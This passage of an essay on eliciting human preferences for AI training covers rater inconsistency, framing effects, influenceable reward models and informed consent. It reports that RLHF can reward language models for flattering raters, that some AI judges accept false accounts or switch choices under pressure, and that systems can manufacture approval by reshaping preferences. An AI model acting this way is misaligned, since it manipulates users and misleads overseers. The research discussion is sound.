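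Some of these raters may have had reasons for changing their ratings. In an opening turn, a greeting appeared next to replies from other models, so a person using the slider to rank them could score the same greeting higher when the other replies were worse. Later in a conversation, a person's rating of a polite sign-off could depend on whether the advice before it was useful. Kirk and colleagues also accept that a sliding scale adds some noise to one person's ratings.

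Even if the greeting ratings are true non-attitudes, they matter little for an AI system's values. Ghafouri and colleagues class most of the cases that matter more, such as the one about Kanye West, as constructed. In these cases, inconsistency could most easily reflect a real but complicated view.

### One dangerous request in two wordings

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset that Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built for *PluriHarms*, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. In 240 of 673 comparisons between ratings of similar prompts (35.7 per cent), the ratings were at least 15 points apart. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. A careful rater could rightly give different ratings to the prompts in those four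 pairs.

The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged that the two prompts made the same request.

| Subject of both prompts | Average mark for each prompt | Raters within 15 points | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89% | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63% | 22% |
| Tampering with a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58% | 24% |

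On these pairs, 71 per cent of ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17 per cent were more than 30 apart. In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and ignore the alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the rater was responding to the wording.

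The two requests can be read differently, since ignoring alarms sounds like sabotage, while maximising power sounds like an engineer's aim, however reckless. The way Li and colleagues built the dataset adds to this doubt. They had a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and chose at most two for the final set. The most similar prompts may therefore be versions that the model wrote to differ in harm. A single researcher judged which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say independent checks would help.

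Li and colleagues also chose mostly borderline prompts, on which people were likely to disagree, so inconsistency may be rarer in ordinary training data. In a further survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, two of the 15 participants (about 13 per cent) changed their marks by at least 15 points when only the wording changed.

The dataset also contains evidence of stable individual views. Li and colleagues found that AI systems predicted harm ratings significantly better when adapted to individual raters. If ratings depended only on the wording of each prompt, knowing how a person had rated other prompts would not help. This result is compatible with Fischhoff's middle position, in which people have some firm values and derive the rest.

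### Removing the inconsistent raters

Inconsistency matters more for training if it pushes ratings in one direction, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that it does. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by type of harm, such as harm to children or loss of privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of her marks within a type by the variance expected if her marks were grouped at random. A ratio near 1 means her marks are no more alike within a type than across types, and a low ratio means they are much more alike.

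Raters with ratios below the median gave marks 13.2 points higher on average than the others. The researchers also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking their majority verdict, with a mark of 50 as the threshold for "harmful". They report that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues report in their appendix that the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters voted, which would be 11.3 per cent of 150, and on another 11 when only the less consistent ones did. They do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 per cent. The 13.2-point figure is the gap between two halves of the raters, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

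A more serious problem with the ratio is that it can penalise careful raters. Suppose five prompts concern harm to children and range from a parent's question about online safety to a request for help with grooming. One rater reads each prompt closely and gives 5, 20, 50, 80 and 100. Another gives 90 to anything involving children and danger. The first rater may look inconsistent because her marks vary a lot within the type, while the second looks stable. This pattern is quite likely, because Li and colleagues built the dataset to include requests with different degrees of harm. Raters who mark by topic would also tend to give higher marks, which could explain the 13-point gap without any difference in the quality of raters' preferences.

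The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes which prompts count as harmful, but not that the remaining raters were right or that a system trained on their ratings would behave better. Ghafouri and colleagues say the effect on trained reward models is an open question.

### Whether a better error model is enough

The most important objection that Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that richer models of error can account for the inconsistencies. A rater who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts might simply have a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula would express as a gap of 1.1 points. The researchers agree that training on such a preference can be reasonable. But the same 75 per cent could come from someone who has no preference and happens to see three wordings that favour A and one that favours B. They argue that developers should treat these cases differently,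 and that modelling both with a single noise distribution hides the difference.

Ghafouri and colleagues dispute another objection, that raters are just careless. They argue that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on wording and content, whereas pure carelessness would spread them evenly. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so developers could not remove the problem by screening out people with particular traits.

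Checking for it doesn't have to cost much. They suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't remember their first answer. On a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. They also recommend an "unsure" option, and separate questions about accuracy and clarity instead of one question about overall quality.

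Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a limit of these checks. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass them, even if the developers meant "informative". The checks will also pass someone who gave an arbitrary first answer and stuck to it, like the students who priced the unpleasant noises.

Another objection is that human ratings may matter less as developers rely more on tasks with checkable answers and on AI judges. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that human judgements still define what counts as safe or acceptable, and that developers validate AI judges against them. Wu also found that AI judges don't reliably stick to their choices. He asked 15 language models to choose between two replies, then calmly told each one that it had chosen the other. Nine models almost always corrected him, but six accepted the false account between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. When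 he reported a model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, most of the models switched, at a median rate of 91 per cent among the 13 he tested properly. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer ones may be steadier.

### When there is no preference to estimate

An answer is an error when it doesn't match something it should have matched. In the assistance game, the patient's answer matches her preference nine times in ten. If she has no preference, that statement is meaningless, though the assistant can still do the calculation.

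Suppose an AI assistant asks a patient three times to choose a treatment, always giving survival rates, and she chooses surgery each time. If the assistant treats the answers as independent evidence, it assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to her preferring surgery and stops asking, because no single further answer could change its plan. But if the wording produced all three answers, the assistant has learned only how that wording affects her choice.

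Suppose the assistant varies the wording and gets two answers for surgery and two for radiation, which returns its estimate to 50 per cent. It treats her preference as still undiscovered and calculates that asking another question is worth 3 points more than acting. It may keep asking, because the model does not distinguish between an unknown preference and one that doesn't exist.

The disease problem shows what a more careful statistician can and can't do. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the 1981 shares for the sure programme, 72 per cent under the "saved" wording and 22 per cent under the "die" wording, into score gaps of 0.94 and −1.27. Write θ for the true gap, b₁ for the effect of the first wording and b₂ for the effect of the second:

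θ + b₁ = 0.94

θ + b₂ = −1.27

These are two equations with three unknowns. Subtracting one from the other shows that the effects of the wordings differ by 2.21, but θ could have any value unless the statistician adds an assumption. If the two effects cancel out, θ is −0.16 and the true share for the sure programme is 46 per cent. If the "die" wording has no effect, the share is 22 per cent. If the students had no preference between the programmes, the method would return the same figures, and she could not tell this from the data.

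More data would not help either. The 72 per cent comes from 152 students and has a margin of error of about 7 points. A hundred times as many students would reduce the margin to 0.7 points, but that would only tell her more precisely how people answer under that wording.

Wu observed something similar in a reward model. He swapped half of the choices at random, so the labels contained no information about which reply raters preferred. The model still produced scores, which rose with reply length more strongly than before. He then had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and picked the highest-scoring reply for each prompt. The winning score rose as he included more replies, but a reward model trained on the unswapped choices rated the winners no better than random picks.

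Wu argues that unstable human answers could cause such damage in practice, but his evidence for this step is weaker. In another experiment, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. For four of the pairs, the page asking for their reasons presented the reply they had rejected as their choice. People did not notice 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One praised the rejected reply as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

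This is a good reason to distrust the explanations people give after choosing. But a developer would have recorded each choice before the swap, so the swaps would not have affected the labels. People may have chosen for a reason and then forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Some did not notice the swap but still gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

Wu also reversed the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs where the two scores were closest. This did more damage than reversing the clearest 30 per cent, changing which reply the smaller model preferred in 40 per cent of test pairs rather than 23 per cent. The result suggests that close calls, where people are least likely to have a firm view, need the most care. But people with no preference would answer those pairs haphazardly or follow the wording, rather than give the opposite of the original answer every time.

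In Ghafouri and colleagues' notation, a rater's hidden preference between two options can favour the first, favour the second or be empty. A statistician could include this third possibility in a model and use repeated questions to estimate how likely it is. This would stop the assistant from asking for ever, and it improves on the standard formula. But once the assistant concludes that the patient's preference is empty, inference can't help it choose a treatment, because the assistant is meant to book the one she prefers and there isn't one.

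### Could rational rules correct the answers?

Rodemann and colleagues accept that people's answers conflict but draw a different conclusion. In their view, people are good at recognising sound rules of choice but bad at following them. Someone whose choices are circular has usually lost track of a complicated set of options. An AI system that imitated her answers would copy her confusion instead of serving her interests. They recommend building sound rules of choice into the system from the start.

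In 2022, Jansen and colleagues published a method that uses transitivity to reduce the number of questions. After each answer, the system works out which other preferences the answers so far imply and never asks about those pairs. If a patient prefers surgery to radiation and radiation to drugs, the system infers that she prefers surgery to drugs. The final ranking can therefore never be circular.

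Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment supports part of this argument, since most participants wanted such rules to choose for them. The method is also sound if the patient has a complete ranking and reports it accurately. But suppose that, if the system asked about every pair, she would choose surgery over radiation, radiation over drugs, and drugs over surgery. The system's first two questions then determine the result:

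| First two questions | Her answers | What the system infers | Top treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery or radiation; radiation or drugs | Surgery; radiation | Surgery over drugs | Surgery |
| Radiation or drugs; drugs or surgery | Radiation; drugs | Radiation over surgery | Radiation |
| Drugs or surgery; surgery or radiation | Drugs; surgery | Drugs over radiation | Drugs |

Each ranking is transitive, and the system never detects that her answers conflict. If she has a real preference and one of her answers would have been a mistake, one of these rankings is right, but the system cannot tell which. If she has no preference, the order of the questions has determined her treatment.

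Rodemann and colleagues also describe a case where a rule matched human judgements better than a measure of imitation did. They compared texts that one language model had produced by two methods. A measure of similarity to human writing favoured one method, while a measure of coherence and variety favoured the other. Human judges agreed with the second measure, finding the text it favoured more coherent 66 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that copying what people do can differ from giving them what they like. But the researchers established this by asking people to compare two texts, which is the kind of judgement reward models learn from. The judges also had a clear view in this case.

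A rule against framing effects would have the same problem as transitivity. It would require the patient's answers to match under both wordings, but booking either surgery both times or radiation both times would satisfy it.

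## AI systems that take responsibility for how preferences form

When an AI assistant tells a patient the survival rates for surgery, and the patient then chooses surgery, the assistant has helped produce the choice it acts on when it books the operation. Under a second account of consultation, the people who design and run such a system are responsible for this influence, and must predict how its questions and actions change what people want and set limits on those changes.

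AI systems probably have the most influence on the preferences of people with no settled answer. Kanwal and Tran (*Constructive Alignment*, 2026) cite research in which making a choice changed people's later preferences most when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. They think it implausible that developers could stop AI systems from influencing preferences, and propose governing the influence instead. Their proposal builds on a formal model from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024).

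### Putting the person inside the model

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s and a. A fixed reward function scores every step. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

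Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, to the model. It covers anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The probabilities become T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change what she wants as well as what happens to her. The score becomes R_θ, so the same step can score well under one set of preferences and badly under another.

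The paper's main example is Bob, who uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. The first time he sees this material, he scores it at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores it at 100 each time. If the system stops, he goes back to his original views. Before he converts, Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he comes to believe it, but afterward he wants it always to show it.

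No policy is best according to both Bobs' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. More information wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because they already assume that the system knows every set of preferences Bob could have and how each action would change them. Most people would side with original Bob, but the numbers alone don't justify that. The same numbers can also describe a case where the influence seems welcome, such as Bob hating his piano lessons at first and coming to love them.

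The model allows a person's values to change from moment to moment but assumes she has a complete set of them at each moment, so it can't represent a patient who has no view on surgery. It can represent her only as someone whose view changes easily, or as someone who finds the treatments exactly equal.

### Whose preferences each training method serves

A developer who trains a system as though preferences were fixed still has to get the scores from somebody at some time. Carroll and colleagues compared common training methods by asking which moment's preferences each one approximately serves. The table applies four of their answers to Bob over three steps, with doing nothing valued at 0.

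| Preferences that score each step | Methods that come close to this | Score for showing Bob conspiracy theories three times |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at that step | Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Those he has at the end | Standard RLHF, in which raters judge replies after reading them | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
| Those he had at the start | Learning a reward model once, then training on long conversations | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
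| Those he has at that step, ignoring later steps | Recommender systems that consider only the next click | −100 at the first step, so the system does nothing |

The methods match the rows only approximately, and the matches depend on simplifying assumptions. For example, standard RLHF also resembles the last row because it usually scores one reply at a time.

The second row is the most permissive, since the system gains from converting Bob even if the interaction lasts a single step. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why language models flatter people. If a rater judges a reply after reading it, training can reward the model for winning her over with flattery, an authoritative tone or omissions.

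Serving the person's original preferences seems safer, and in Bob's case it gives the result most people would want. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his preferences, the system would keep him one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticises personalised assistants for targeting a user's current preferences and so failing to allow for changes in the user or in society.

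Original preferences can also lead a person into a life he hates. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although writing poetry would make him miserable. An assistant that serves his original preferences will urge him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he scores every step of that life at −10 once he is a poet.

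Developers also can't solve the problem by choosing how far ahead the system plans. Converting Bob becomes worthwhile only from the third step, so a system that plans one step ahead won't do it. But only a system that plans far enough ahead will avoid clickbait, because a misleading headline gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later.

### Acting only when every preference approves

Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule that avoids picking a moment. A policy is acceptable only if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have:

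EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the preferences θ. Among the acceptable policies, the system must choose one that no other acceptable policy improves on, meaning that none is better by some preferences and at least as good by all the rest.

The rule leaves only inaction for Bob, because original Bob objects to any conspiracy theory, but it may leave too many options for the patient. Suppose she values surgery at 10 and radiation at 6 after hearing survival rates, the reverse after hearing death rates, and going untreated at 0 in both cases. Both treatments beat going untreated by both sets of preferences, but neither treatment beats the other by both. The rule therefore excludes only leaving her untreated, much as Bernheim and Rangel's rule put both treatments above drugs without ranking one above the other.

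Now suppose she could also read a vivid account of an operation that went wrong, after which she would prefer no treatment to surgery. Surgery then fails the test. If a similar account exists for radiation, that fails too, and the assistant must do nothing, even though she would prefer treatment to no treatment in almost every state she could reach. A single state is enough to rule out an option, so the test gets harder to pass as an analyst considers more states. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings inaction may be the only policy that passes, and suggest that developers should then reconsider whether to build the system.

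The rule also has to define doing nothing, which they admit is hard in practice. If the assistant says nothing about treatments, the patient will form her view from whatever her doctor says. Counting this as the neutral case means scrutinizing the assistant's wording but not the doctor's.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran agree that preferences belong inside the model but think the cautious rule is so conservative that it makes the problem trivial. They would let the system change what people want, within limits. Their model has five quantities at each time t:

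- x, the state of the world and the person's circumstances
- θ, her preferences, in four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values
- b, her beliefs about the world
- a, what the system does
- m, the interaction structure, which is how the system presents information, frames options and asks questions.

The first three change together, with probabilities that depend on all five:

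(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ∼ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ).

Separating the interaction structure m from the action a treats the way a system asks as a separate cause of preferences. Recommending surgery is an action, whereas giving the survival rate before the death rate is part of the interaction structure. Kanwal and Tran want the separation to show who is responsible for a change in preferences. Training produces the system's rule for choosing actions, while designers and institutions set the interaction structure. That division suits a website with fixed forms better than a chatbot, which composes its own questions. When a language model writes "10 in 100 die" in mid-conversation, the wording comes from the rule it learned in training, and it is hard to say whether the words belong to a or m.

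The system's goal is to improve the person's true well-being over the whole interaction. It can't observe her well-being, so it has to estimate it from what she says and does. Five constraints, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences, limit how it may pursue this goal.

| Constraint | What it requires | What it could mean for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of her preferences, added up over time, stays below a limit | The assistant doesn't play on a wish to get treatment over with if that would undermine her commitment to her children |
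| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she does not strongly prefer a course that was readily available | Six months later, she still approves of the decision |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to those she would have had under a comparison policy | Talking to the assistant doesn't move her far from where she would otherwise have ended up |
| Epistemic integrity | Errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences do not grow, on average | She doesn't come to think that "survive" means "be cured" |
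| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it favours keeping her options open | It suggests a second opinion before an operation that surgeons can't reverse |

The rule about beliefs resembles the building code's check that people have taken in the information. The code has no counterpart to the limit on influence, because it concerns how well a person thinks, not how far her preferences move. Kanwal and Tran add that the requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence, so a program that people consult once may not need any of them.

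### Measuring influence

For bounded influence, write π for the system's policy and π₀ for the comparison policy, known as the baseline. The gap between them at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where E stands for the average over all the ways the interaction could go and d is a measure of distance. The constraint limits the total of the gaps and the size of each one:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t.

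Suppose we score the patient's leaning from 0 (sure of radiation) to 100 (sure of surgery). Let d be the difference between two scores, and set B at 20 and δ at 10. She talks to the assistant three times. Possible baselines include a leaflet and a conversation with a doctor.

| Conversation | With the assistant | With a leaflet | Gap | With a doctor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
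| 1 | 56 | 50 | 6 | 55 | 1 |
| 2 | 60 | 52 | 8 | 59 | 1 |
| 3 | 62 | 52 | 10 | 60 | 2 |
| Total | | | 24 | | 4 |

The assistant's policy is inadmissible when compared with the leaflet, because the gaps total 24, which is over the limit, even though no single gap exceeds 10. It passes easily when compared with the doctor. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting, and suggest that a teaching program might be compared with a human tutor. They also accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline where a person's existing course reflects addiction, violence or discrimination, because leaving her alone could then do more harm than influencing her.

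They are less informative about people who have no preference to start from. The 50 in the first row could describe a patient who has thought hard and is torn, or one who has never considered the matter. If she has never considered it, both the leaflet and the assistant build a preference. The gap then measures how far the assistant's influence differs from the leaflet's, which is useful to know, but it doesn't measure a change from an earlier preference, because she had none.

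The formula can also miss influence that averages out across patients. Suppose the assistant picks at random whether to state survival or death rates, and the wording moves each patient 30 points towards surgery or 30 points towards radiation. The average stays at 50. If the baseline is also 50, the gap is zero and the policy passes however strict the limits are. Measuring the gap for each person would avoid this, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the assistant.

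Time causes another problem. A lasting shift of 2 points counts again in every conversation, so it exceeds a limit of 20 at the eleventh. A shift of 10 points that lasts for one conversation counts once and is within both limits, even if she books her operation in that conversation.

### What experiments have found so far

Carroll and colleagues use only invented examples and leave tests with real human data to future work. Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch but do not test it. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed, but expressing an emotion is quite different from forming a preference.

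Closer evidence comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 200 American adults. The paper reports that people who reasoned about a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gave more priority to personal concerns than a control group whose AI material was not interactive. The researchers had told the models only to act as thinking partners and had not mentioned values. The shift had faded by the next task. Participants also reused words and ideas from their own conversations in the advice they then wrote, though the experiment detected no convergence in that advice.

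A shift this brief would use up little of a total influence budget, but it was present while people were making up their minds. For a patient choosing once between surgery and radiation, the limit on each gap would matter much more than the limit on the total. But the experiment measured which values people put first, so it doesn't show that the conversations changed anyone's decision.

In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice right after the conversation, so the effect may have been temporary, as the paper notes.

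Over longer periods, people's general wishes look steadier. In September 2025, *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed people who had contributed to Kirk and colleagues' dataset in late 2023 by describing how they wanted AI systems to behave. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent. When shown their earlier statements, 92 per cent agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This is evidence against the idea that heavy use changes what people want, but it is weaker than it seems, because agreeing with one's own past words is easy and someone starting afresh might have written something different. A broad wish, such as for honesty, can also persist while a person's answers to particular questions vary with the wording.

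### Approval that the system has produced

Even a perfect measure of influence would not show which influences are good. To judge that, Kanwal and Tran rely on true well-being, which includes both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of the person's own preferences. They acknowledge that no one can observe it directly. People without settled answers present a further difficulty, because part of their well-being depends on preferences that the system is helping to form. A patient whom the assistant has led to prefer surgery may be more satisfied with surgery for that reason. Like reward models, this approach assumes a true value that cannot be observed, but for the whole interaction rather than a single reply.

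Reflective endorsement avoids guessing at well-being by asking the person afterwards. But converted Bob also approves of what the system did to him, which is why Carroll and colleagues found that serving a person's final preferences places almost no limit on what a system may do. Kanwal and Tran make this objection to systems that only satisfy expressed preferences, which they say can't distinguish respecting people from shaping what they want. They claim less for their own constraint, admitting that the answer depends on when the person is asked and that any way of eliciting it involves value judgements. They rely on their other four constraints to rule out a system that manufactures approval.

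Checking whether a patient's preferences are coherent may not reveal an assistant's influence on them, because the assistant could remove her inner conflict by persuading her to care less about whatever counts against its recommendation. Students in a study by Simon and colleagues similarly came to care less about what their chosen job lacked. Kanwal and Tran suggest resolving conflicts by revising practical goals to fit deeper commitments, but someone who takes a less demanding job and finds that she likes the free time may reasonably revise the deeper commitment instead.

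Later approval would still be worth recording. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser-based tool that asks people to evaluate an AI system's output when they receive it and again later in the decision, when they may have seen how it turned out. Eight people used it for two weeks, which is enough to try out a method but not to estimate how often people change their minds. If a patient approves of an assistant's advice on the day and regrets it after treatment, the assistant's developers learn something they would have missed from her first rating alone. If she approves both times, the advice may have been good, or it may have shaped the preferences she now judges it by.

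### What a better-informed person would want

One way to discount manufactured approval is to ask what the person would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought them through. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) regard this as a partial solution in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. It works when she changes her mind because she has learned something, as when a patient discovers that radiation requires daily hospital visits. It doesn't settle cases in which her preferences drift or she sets out to change them, because the new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones.

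In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the theory that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealised version of her would value. He argues that the theory has trouble even with a person who knows everything. Somebody has to choose how to idealise her, and different procedures may produce different versions of her.

He imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, regularly turns its readers into egoists. She would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. Adding the novel to a list of everything she must know doesn't show which description is right. Order may matter as well. A patient who reads every account of surgery and every account of radiation might reach a different view depending on which she read first.

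A person could choose the idealisation procedure by her current standards, but these may conflict with one another or be mistaken. If she chooses by the standards she would have after idealisation, the method is circular, and many procedures would lead her to approve of them, just as someone brainwashed thoroughly enough will endorse the brainwashing. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness, even when the person is better informed.

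Carlsmith still sees a use for reflection. Different idealised versions of a person might agree on a good deal, and if all of them reject an option, that is a strong reason against it. An assistant could rule out a quack remedy because no informed version of the patient would want it. But it could not use this method to choose between surgery and radiation if her informed versions disagree. On his view, she then has to make her values by choosing, since no fact about what she would become can settle the matter.

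### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim to meet normative standards suited to its social role, rather than to satisfy preferences. The people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. For example, someone who hires a translator expects accuracy and discretion, whatever else she wants that day. The system still has to learn what its user prefers, but its role determines how it should use that knowledge.

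Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers who use RLHF are in effect already training AI to meet a standard, although they describe it as learning preferences. Raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they want for themselves. Learning a reward function from such choices is reasonable for limited tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against comfort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to extending the method to a general assistant that helps someone for years in all areas of life.

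The ideal assistant they describe doesn't presume to know what the person values, or assume that a preference from one setting holds in another. It recognises that some options may not be comparable, and then helps her make an informed choice without claiming to know which option is best. It respects values that may matter more than her immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating her. It also respects other people, and may refuse to harm them.

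An assistant meant to help a patient choose well, rather than find out which treatment she prefers, can still help when she has no preference. It can explain the treatments, correct her mistakes and show her what each would mean for the things she cares about. It can do this without estimating her true well-being or using an earlier preference as a baseline. Much of this help would apply equally to a patient who already had a firm view, so the assistant would not have to work out in advance whether a patient had one.

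The proposal is weakest on influence. The ideal assistant lets values change in acceptable ways, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. The standards don't settle whether the assistant should state the survival rate or the death rate first. The researchers also admit that they have no definitive list of standards, and think society has to decide on one.

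Deciding on standards means asking people, and those who have never thought about how an assistant should present risks may not have settled answers about that either. Standards do have the practical advantage that people can debate them in advance and revise them over many cases, whereas a patient may have to choose her treatment this week, with an assistant whose first sentence already affects how she sees it.

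## Consultation as a decision by the principal rather than a measurement

On a third account of consultation, a principal's answer matters because the decision is hers to make, whether or not she had a preference beforehand. A diner who has given no thought to supper reads a menu for ten seconds and tells the waiter she will have the fish. The fish's position on the menu may have swayed her, but she has still ordered it, and the waiter doesn't need to know what she wanted before she sat down.

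On this account, the principal's answer is a decision, which can be defective because she misunderstood the options, gave in to pressure or had no right to decide. It can't be wrong in the way a measurement can, by failing to match the thing measured. A system that consults her in this way therefore checks the conditions in which she answered, rather than looking for a hidden preference that her answer ought to match.

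### Consent without a prior preference

This problem arose in medicine before it arose in AI. The philosopher Douglas MacLean discussed it in an unpublished 1991 paper that Slovic summarises. Patients had traditionally left decisions to their doctors, but some doctors were moving to shared decision making, in which the doctor informs and advises and the patient is mainly responsible for choosing. This respects the patient's autonomy in difficult and momentous decisions, and protects the doctor from the charge of imposing a treatment the patient did not want.

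Both advantages seem to depend on the doctor supplying the facts and the patient supplying the values. MacLean argued that if patients construct their preferences while the doctor informs them, describes the options and asks for an answer, the rationale for the shared model cannot be defended.

MacLean thought the doctor's role became more difficult and riskier, because doctors were helping to construct the patient's preferences and had to do so consciously, without dominating the patient. He gave no simple guidelines, but he argued that the conversation must be more involved and interactive than usual for informed consent to have any value.

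Slovic suggests that doctor and patient weigh different reasons until the patient has a rationale for her choice. Having that rationale might also protect her from regret. One patient might work out which treatment has the best expected result, and another might take the one that lets her keep working. Slovic thinks quite different justifications can be equally legitimate if people reach them thoughtfully.

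Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel, writing in the medical journal *JAMA* in 1992, showed that doctors need not assume a patient arrives with fixed values. They described four models of the relationship:

| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's job |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | The same as the doctor's | Pick the best treatment and encourage the patient to accept it |
| Informative | Fixed, and known to the patient | Supply the facts and carry out the patient's choice |
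| Interpretive | Unformed or in conflict | Help the patient work out what her values are |
| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Discuss which health-related values are worth pursuing, without coercion |

MacLean's argument counts most against the informative model. The Emanuels preferred the deliberative model, in which the doctor openly tries to influence what the patient values. They also warned that, under the interpretive model, a doctor with little time may impose his own values while believing he is putting the patient's into words, and a frightened patient unsure of her views may accept them too easily.

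The usual definition of consent doesn't require a prior preference either. In 1986 Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp defined informed consent as an autonomous authorisation, which the patient gives intentionally, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. She can meet these conditions even if she had no view when she arrived. Kanwal and Tran mention a related approach in bioethics, which rests consent on the patient's capacity to decide and separates autonomous preferences from those that coercion or illness has produced. Both tests concern how the patient reached her decision, so a preference she formed during the appointment can pass. The difficulty is deciding whether a doctor's choice of words can amount to control.

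### What "wants" refers to when nothing is settled

Many researchers describe the aim of AI alignment in terms of what people want. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, the researcher Paul Christiano called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want it to do. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its principal likes them, but she prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned, because it was trying to get her what she wanted.

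In that example she does prefer oranges. If she has never tasted either fruit, "what she wants" picks out nothing for the assistant to aim at. Christiano has acknowledged that this phrase is even more problematic than "trying", and regards clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. For a principal with no settled answer, it could mean at least three things:

- **The preference she has now.** She has none between these options, so the definition gives the assistant no goal.
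- **The preference she will have later.** The assistant's own conduct helps to determine this, so an assistant could do what she wants by changing what she wants.
- **What she tells the assistant to do, knowing that she is deciding.** This exists once she has spoken, but it gives no help with how to ask her.

The last reading treats her answer as a decision. It also fits Christiano's definition better than it first appears, because someone with no view about the treatments usually has wishes about how the decision is made. She may want to see the figures, take her time or have the final say. Christiano holds that an aligned system would act on these wishes. When deciding whether to ask her a question, for example, it would consider how important the decision is to her, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be.

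An assistant trying to do what such a patient wants would therefore help her decide in the way she prefers. This works only if she has a view about how to decide. A patient who has never faced a serious illness may not know whether she wants to hear every risk, and the assistant then has the same problem with the conversation that it had with the treatment.

The principal may also want someone else to choose. If she understands that she is handing over the decision, doing so is itself a decision, and an assistant that insisted she weigh the options herself would be overriding it. But an assistant that accepts has authority to choose and no instruction about how, since she has no preference for it to follow.

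### What developers tell their assistants to do

Two leading developers publish descriptions of how they want their AI models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers Claude models, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which has a new version dated 29 October 2026, covers GPT models. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as described.

Anthropic wants Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what a user wants, to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from. These rules suit a person who knows what she wants but hasn't fully expressed it. A patient who asks which treatment would be better for her may have made a clear request and still have no preference that a clarifying question could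 reveal.

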